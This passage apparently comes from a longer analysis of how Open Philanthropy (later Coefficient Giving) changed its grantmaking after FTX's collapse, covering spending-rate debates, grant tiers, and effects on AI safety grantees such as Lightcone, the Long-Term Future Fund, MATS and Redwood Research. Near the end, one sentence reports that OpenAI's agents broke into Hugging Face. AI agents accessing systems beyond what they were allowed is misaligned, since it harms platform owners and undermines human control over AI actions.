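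Karnofsky had expected longtermist funding to be "flat or up", and in 2023 it did not rise much. Berger blamed a shortage of staff. Between 2019 and 2022, catastrophic-risk grantmaking had grown more than sevenfold while the number of programme staff had only doubled. The shortage also helps explain why a tier 5 grant had to be quick to investigate, since a mediocre grant that took weeks of a grantmaker's time could displace a better one. If the supply of good projects stopped growing, Open Philanthropy would have to either lower the bar or move the money elsewhere, and in 2024 it had not decided which.

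### Objection: AI may not leave 20 years

Bogdan Ionut Cirstea asked Karnofsky why the plan covered 20 to 50 years when many forecasters expected transformative AI much sooner. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Cirstea suggested spending at least the AI money over 5–10 years. By the formula above, that is 13–23% of it a year, or three to six times the inferred rate. Another commenter, Robi Rahman, thought it made no sense to fund 50 years of alignment research if human-level AI was 20 years away.

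Karnofsky replied in March 2023 that even someone who expected AI well within 20 years might want to hold money back, because there could be a "crunch time" shortly before transformative AI when funders would know much better what to pay for. He added that even a 10–25% chance that AI would take longer was some reason to keep a reserve. He also thought grants just below the bar were not good enough to justify spending faster, although that could change. Tristan Cook, who had modelled the question, agreed that a funder might sensibly save a large share of its money for crunch time.

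Waiting paid off as an investment: available assets roughly doubled between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, so money held back could buy about twice as much. But the case for waiting also depends on a funder being able to spend a reserve well at short notice, and Coefficient Giving has since given reasons to doubt that. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking argued that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. In earlier advice to other donors, Coefficient Giving admitted that it had been slow to act on its view that better AI was making technical safety research more valuable.

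Open Philanthropy's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and in September 2026 they were on track to exceed $1 billion for the year. Karnofsky could fairly call this the crunch time he had wanted to save for. Even so, some of the organisations now growing quickly could have started in 2023, and Open Philanthropy's low spending rate then suggests that it could have afforded to fund them.

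### Objection: the tiers were secret

Karnofsky wrote that he could not say much publicly about the bar because it was defined by comparison with particular grants that his staff knew well. The commenter weeatquince asked him to publish the whole list of grants, pointing out that GiveWell is open about which charities it considers good enough. The commenter argued that people starting new projects would then know what Open Philanthropy wanted, other donors could fill funding gaps, and outsiders could challenge the rankings.

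Others saw problems. Aleks_K thought readers would treat a tier as a verdict on an organisation, when it applied only to one grant and partly reflected private information. Belfield estimated that Open Philanthropy would have to consult 100–120 grantees, many of whom would want to argue about their tier. A commenter named Jason thought a list made so quickly might place grants a tier too high or too low. If so, many grants near the published line between tiers 4 and 5 could have been on the wrong side of it.

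Several grantees were willing to go public anyway, including the heads of Rethink Priorities and Lightcone. Jonas Vollmer also volunteered the Atlas Fellowship but withdrew the offer a few days later because he no longer trusted readers to interpret the tiers correctly. Several commenters also proposed telling each grantee its own tier in private, which would avoid most of these worries. As far as Peter Wildeford of Rethink Priorities knew, Open Philanthropy did not do this either. The information would have been useful to grantees about to make hiring decisions, even if it was accurate only to within a tier. When Karnofsky returned to the discussion in March, he answered other questions but not the request for the list.

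### Objection: new donors would come

In November 2022, some readers thought Open Philanthropy should spend more rather than less. A commenter named Jakob pointed out that FTX's grantees were already at work and had been vetted by people Open Philanthropy trusted, so rescuing them would be unusually good value. James Ozden replied that FTX had chosen them when money was plentiful, so they might not meet a stricter standard, and that giving them three months of funding to wind down might be kinder than funding them for another year.

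Denkenberger went further and questioned whether the bar had to rise at all. If effective altruism kept producing billionaires, Open Philanthropy could continue spending at the 2022 rate, or faster, and leave later projects to later donors. Jakob partly agreed. He argued that a funder that expects its bar to fall should lower it now, because otherwise it will turn down better grants today than those it makes later. But he thought an unexpected loss as large as FTX's collapse must still raise the bar somewhat, since it also reduces the money a funder can expect in future.

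Jakob's position seems right in principle, and its practical implications depend on how much new money is likely to come. In late 2022 Open Philanthropy had good reason to be wary of such forecasts, because it had just lost the tens of billions it expected from FTX. By July 2026, when it halved the health bar, it had adopted something like Denkenberger's view. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes the expected money as the product of three uncertain quantities: the value of the assets behind it, the share of them that goes to philanthropy soon, and the share of that philanthropy that goes to health and wellbeing. If each quantity were half its forecast, an eighth of the expected money would arrive.

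## What happened to AI safety grantees?

FTX's collapse left some AI safety organisations without money they had counted on. Others had already received FTX grants and faced clawbacks, which are demands from a bankrupt company's estate for the return of recent payments. Open Philanthropy was the obvious alternative funder, but it had just paused most new longtermist commitments.

### Emergency funding for FTX's grantees

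Soon after the collapse, Open Philanthropy invited applications from Future Fund grantees who worked on AI risk, biosecurity or building the longtermist community. The form was short, and applicants mainly attached what they had already sent to the Future Fund. Grantees could apply if their money had never arrived, or if they had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's customers and creditors.

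Open Philanthropy judged these applications by the same standard as its other longtermist grants, though it gave some weight to stability and continuity. It warned that the standard was likely to rise and that a sizeable share of applicants might not meet it. It did not plan to insure grantees against clawbacks. One reader thought insurance could backfire, because creditors are more likely to sue someone who can pay.

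Berger wrote in March 2024 that Open Philanthropy had helped some of the affected organisations and that their applications had included strong opportunities. He did not say how many it had helped or how much they received, so it is hard to tell how much of the lost money Open Philanthropy replaced.

The pause also slowed grants to everyone else. Open Philanthropy's website lists only seven AI grants for December 2022, totaling $1.3 million, compared with a monthly average of about $6 million that year. The largest was $625,000. Monthly totals vary a lot, but this pattern fits the policy of making only urgent and mostly small grants during the pause.

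Existing grantees also had reason to worry. A reader asked whether to expect a wave of discontinued projects. Karnofsky replied that he expected more of them than usual, but that Open Philanthropy generally tried to give organisations time to plan.

### Giving FTX's money back

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems act in line with human interests, easily managed without the $1.25 million it had received from the FTX Foundation in 2022. It had not spent most of the money, and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. ARC concluded in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and promised to set it aside. It returned the grant in 2024, minus legal and administrative costs.

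Open Philanthropy may have been one of them. In the month FTX failed, it recommended a grant of exactly $1.25 million over two years to the Alignment Research Center, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* (2022). Neither organisation describes this grant as a replacement, so the matching amounts could be a coincidence.

Lightcone Infrastructure had a much harder time. It runs LessWrong, an online forum where people publish a lot of AI safety research, and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. FTX had encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively, though it never paid directly for Lighthaven. Lightcone bought a hotel for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million renovating it.

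In June 2023 Lightcone's head, Habryka, asked donors for $3–6 million for the next 12 months and said that money had been tight since FTX collapsed (*Lightcone Infrastructure/LessWrong is looking for funding*, 2023). He expected to spend about $1.7 million on the hotel's upkeep and loan interest, $1.5 million on core salaries and $500,000 on other projects. Clawbacks could cost anything from nothing to $4 million, which could make them Lightcone's largest expense.

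Lightcone Infrastructure returned about half of its FTX money and spent another 15% of the original amount on legal fees, according to its late 2024 appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. It therefore lost about 65% of what it had received, even though it had already spent money on the work. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and an associated fund provided $1.7 million towards the settlement. Part of this was an advance, and Lightcone expected Tallinn to withhold half of his future donations until they had covered $1.29 million. Lightcone's yearly budget fell from about $8 million to $3 million.

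Lightcone closed the Lightcone Offices, a shared workspace, in March 2023, partly for reasons that predated FTX's collapse. *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* quotes a statement in which Habryka said he had already been losing trust in the effective altruism and AI safety communities, and that the collapse made his doubts much stronger.

That October Open Philanthropy recommended $2.96 million over two years for Lightcone, most of it for LessWrong. Good Ventures' *Lightcone Infrastructure — General Support (2023)* (2023) describes $370,000 of this as an "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work. An exit grant gives an organisation time to adjust before support ends, as Karnofsky had said Open Philanthropy would try to do. The higher bar may have been why Open Philanthropy ended this support, but the grant description gives no reason. Habryka later wrote that the cut was a large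 part of why Lightcone stopped working on Lightspeed Grants, a programme he had built partly to attract new donors to the field.

### A fund for small projects runs short

The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants, many of them to people starting out in AI safety research. In August 2023 it and the EA Infrastructure Fund, both run by EA Funds, announced that they were unexpectedly short of money. The Long-Term Future Fund wanted to give out $1 million a month. EA Funds expected the public to donate about $120,000 a month, and Open Philanthropy had offered to add $2 for every $1 they gave. That would bring the total to about $360,000 a month, about $640,000 short of the goal.

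Linch (2023), one of the fund's managers, attributed much of the fall in donations to FTX, partly because its collapse had left other longtermist organisations needing money too. Poor returns on technology shares and cryptocurrency probably also contributed. The market therefore hurt AI safety independently of Good Ventures, because small donors had lost money as well.

Open Philanthropy's matching offer replaced the fixed grants it had been making. The stated reason for the change was independence, not the higher bar. The chairs of both funds worked for Open Philanthropy, and after the Future Fund disappeared, both organisations wanted the field to have a funder that was clearly separate from Open Philanthropy. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy said matching was meant to increase the influence of other donors who thought the funds were worth supporting.

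A fund could get more money from Open Philanthropy after the change. By Linch's figures, Open Philanthropy gave the Long-Term Future Fund about $3 million in 2022, 40% of the $7.4 million donated to it, and gave the EA Infrastructure Fund about $8.4 million, 84% of its $10 million. The new match depended on how much other donors gave and was worth up to $3.5 million for each fund over six months. The Long-Term Future Fund had reached that limit by December, so it got more from Open Philanthropy in under five months than in the whole of 2022. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which had depended far more on Open Philanthropy, had qualified for only $1.3 million.

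In the meantime, researchers had to wait for funding or do without it. Lawrence Chan had assessed a batch of AI safety applications for the Long-Term Future Fund and wanted to fund a third to a half of them, but the fund was on track to support far fewer. Many applicants had just finished MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and wanted to continue projects they had started there.

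Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, guessed that $100 in August was as useful as $140 would be three months later. A reader asked why the fund didn't pay grantees in instalments. Linch replied that researchers with only three months of funding would spend much of that time looking for other jobs, and some would leave for universities or companies.

By mid-September, donations and matching had brought in about $3.3 million. That was enough to give out $550,000 a month, a little over half the target. Linch no longer considered the fund severely short of money, but thought it could still use more.

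### Flat funding and too few grantmakers

Karnofsky predicted that Open Philanthropy's longtermist funding would stay flat or rise despite the higher bar. This is hard to test for AI alone, because the annual reviews do not give comparable AI totals for every year. The 2022 figure below is the sum of published grants in the AI risk category. The 2024 and 2025 figures cover technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, so they are comparable with each other but not with the 2022 figure.

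| Year | All recommended grants | AI safety grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | over $400 million | no total given |
| 2022 | over $650 million | at least $72 million |
| 2023 | over $750 million | no total given |
| 2024 | roughly $670 million (inferred) | $168 million |
| 2025 | over $1 billion | $351 million |

The total for 2024 is inferred from Coefficient Giving's statement that its giving rose by over 50% in 2025.

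Karnofsky's prediction only just held up at first. Longtermist grantmaking grew considerably in 2022, according to Berger, and stayed near that level in 2023. But although Open Philanthropy's funding was flat, the field had less money overall because FTX's funding had ended.

Many grantees could also have lost support while total spending stayed flat. On Karnofsky's and Belfield's figures, roughly $70 million a year of the old grants would not have met the new bar. If past grantees had all applied again for the same work, Open Philanthropy could have rejected those grants and spent the money on stronger projects, including some at organisations that FTX used to fund.

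Berger blamed the slow growth on a staff shortage, and by 2022 each programme employee handled about three and a half times as much money as in 2019. Open Philanthropy was then poorly placed to respond when ChatGPT made AI risk a mainstream concern and new opportunities appeared.

Berger thought Open Philanthropy's careful hiring process had been too slow. Few other funders worked on catastrophic risks, so there were few experienced people to recruit. Before January 2024, the four most senior programme leaders in this area had all been at Open Philanthropy for at least five years. Berger admitted that he had almost missed hiring the person who took charge of the whole portfolio. A hiring round that began in late 2023 was expected to add 10 to 15 people.

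Grantees could therefore be desperate for money while their largest funder was giving less than it could afford. Someone had to investigate each grant, and a small grant can take almost as much work as a large one. Outside funds could take on some of this work. EA Funds made over 300 grants of less than $300,000 in 2022, using mostly part-time managers, but it had trouble hiring too. Linch worried that no good candidate would want to chair a fund that might not have enough money to give away.

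### Wytham Abbey

A higher bar usually doesn't affect past grants, because the grantees have already spent the money. Wytham Abbey was an exception because the grant had gone toward a building. Open Philanthropy had helped the charity Effective Ventures buy it as a venue for workshops, retreats and conferences, hoping to avoid the cost and trouble of hiring private venues. They agreed in advance that Effective Ventures would sell it if it wasn't cost-effective enough.

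People did use the venue, but the grant was made during the FTX boom, and Berger judged that it would not meet Open Philanthropy's later, higher bar. By March 2024, Open Philanthropy had asked Effective Ventures to sell the venue. The proceeds would go towards the charity's running costs and other projects.

Selling the abbey makes sense even if it was as useful as its buyers had hoped, because the money could achieve more elsewhere once FTX's collapse had left good projects without funding. Lighthaven, a product of the same boom, was in a different position because it could charge for events. In 2024 it earned about $1.8 million and cost $2.6 million, including $1 million in interest. Lightcone expected it to break even in 2025, in which case it would no longer need donations to stay open.

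Berger regretted the Wytham Abbey grant for another reason. He was co-chief executive when Open Philanthropy approved it, and he had not objected because he saw no major risk to Open Philanthropy. He had not foreseen that critics would mock an "effective altruist castle", or that this would harm the reputations of people who had nothing to do with it. He now wanted a higher bar for anything that might look extravagant, a standard that has little to do with how much money a funder has.

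### Good Ventures narrows its giving

In June 2024, Good Ventures decided to stop funding several smaller areas within its existing causes and, by default, not to enter new ones in the near term. Open Philanthropy estimated that the areas being dropped made up less than 5% of annual grantmaking, or under $38 million a year based on the 2023 total. It said one area it could not now enter with Good Ventures' money was research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration. Readers also listed wild animal and invertebrate welfare, and Lightcone reported that Good Ventures would no longer fund work to build the rationality community, which centres on LessWrong.

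Good Ventures wrote that it made these cuts because covering so many areas had "stretched us too thin" and its leaders wanted to concentrate on work they felt more committed to. A shortage of money after the 2022 losses does not explain the cuts, since available assets had been recovering and Good Ventures planned to keep increasing its grants. It also said that the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and did not reflect on the value of the grantees' work.

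Moskovitz elaborated in the comments on Open Philanthropy's announcement. (His name no longer appears there, but the replies address him as Dustin.) He wrote that every cause took some of his energy, and that this was harder to justify when he was not convinced. For example, he was not persuaded that money for insect welfare would do more good than money for chickens, cows or pigs. He also felt responsible for what his money paid for, and did not want to discover that it had given a platform to somebody he loathed.

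One reader suggested giving an independent organisation a large endowment, so that Good Ventures would not have to answer for the organisation's choices. Moskovitz had once proposed something similar, but his team had told him that critics would blame him anyway. As an example, he said that many people in San Francisco resented him for supporting a controversial district attorney. He had not voted for the man, but in 2019 Good Ventures had made a grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported the district attorney.

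Habryka thought the real issue was Moskovitz's reputation. Moskovitz at first largely agreed with a similar suggestion, but later withdrew that reply because he thought readers had misunderstood it. He called "PR risk" too narrow an explanation, since the grants also took up attention, caused stress and used up political influence. The two accounts largely overlap, because defending an unpopular grant takes time and energy as well as goodwill. Neither account suggests that the grants had been judged poor value for money.

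FTX may still have had an indirect influence. Moskovitz wrote that capital had come to feel almost infinite, and that he and his colleagues had treated their other resources the same way. FTX had also seemed to be the first of a broader group of funders. When it disappeared, he became "quite fixated" on finding other donors to share the burden.

Open Philanthropy's staff would also be stricter about grants that might take up a lot of Good Ventures' limited attention. As a combined result, Lightcone lost sources that had provided two-thirds of its 2022 funding, by its own rough estimate. Repaying the settlement advance would take another sixth, leaving a sixth.

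Good Ventures partly reversed course in October 2025. It became open again to funding work on digital minds, and willing to consider more right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas case by case.

### From shortage to rapid growth

Technical AI safety research was slow to benefit from the recovery in assets. Open Philanthropy gave it $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. Early in 2025, staff concluded that more capable AI models had made safety experiments more productive, so the main limits were now money and talent rather than a lack of promising research directions. They published a detailed call for proposals and changed the approval process to make decisions faster. The 2025 money went to more than 200 grants, averaging less than $800,000 each.

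MATS, whose graduates were competing for the Long-Term Future Fund's limited money in 2023, is one of the clearest success stories. Open Philanthropy first supported it in 2019, with $250,000, when it was a side project run by students. Its first group had five fellows, and the program had no permanent full-time staff at the time. By 2026 MATS was training several groups a year, each of around 100 people, and accepting 4–7% of applicants. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. Berger disclosed in Coefficient Giving's letter that his wife works there.

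Other organisations now receive grants that would have been unusually large even at the height of the FTX boom. Stan reported in September 2026 that Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, was funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Redwood's main grant from Open Philanthropy in 2022 was $10.7 million. Shortly before Stan's report, OpenAI hired Redwood as one of two outside groups to investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

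Staff time remained scarce. In March 2026 Berger warned that Coefficient Giving's AI grants might not increase dramatically that year. Its grantmakers could give existing organisations more money or help to create new ones. Creating organisations takes far more work per dollar at first but can bring benefits later. If they had to choose, he preferred long-term growth. Recruiting grantmakers was difficult because some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies.

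Six months later, AI commitments were on track to reach almost three times the 2025 total, so the shortage of grantmakers slowed growth much less than he had feared. Larger grants may be part of the reason. A grant the size of Redwood's is worth more than 45 average technical grants from 2025, but it does not take 45 times as long to investigate.
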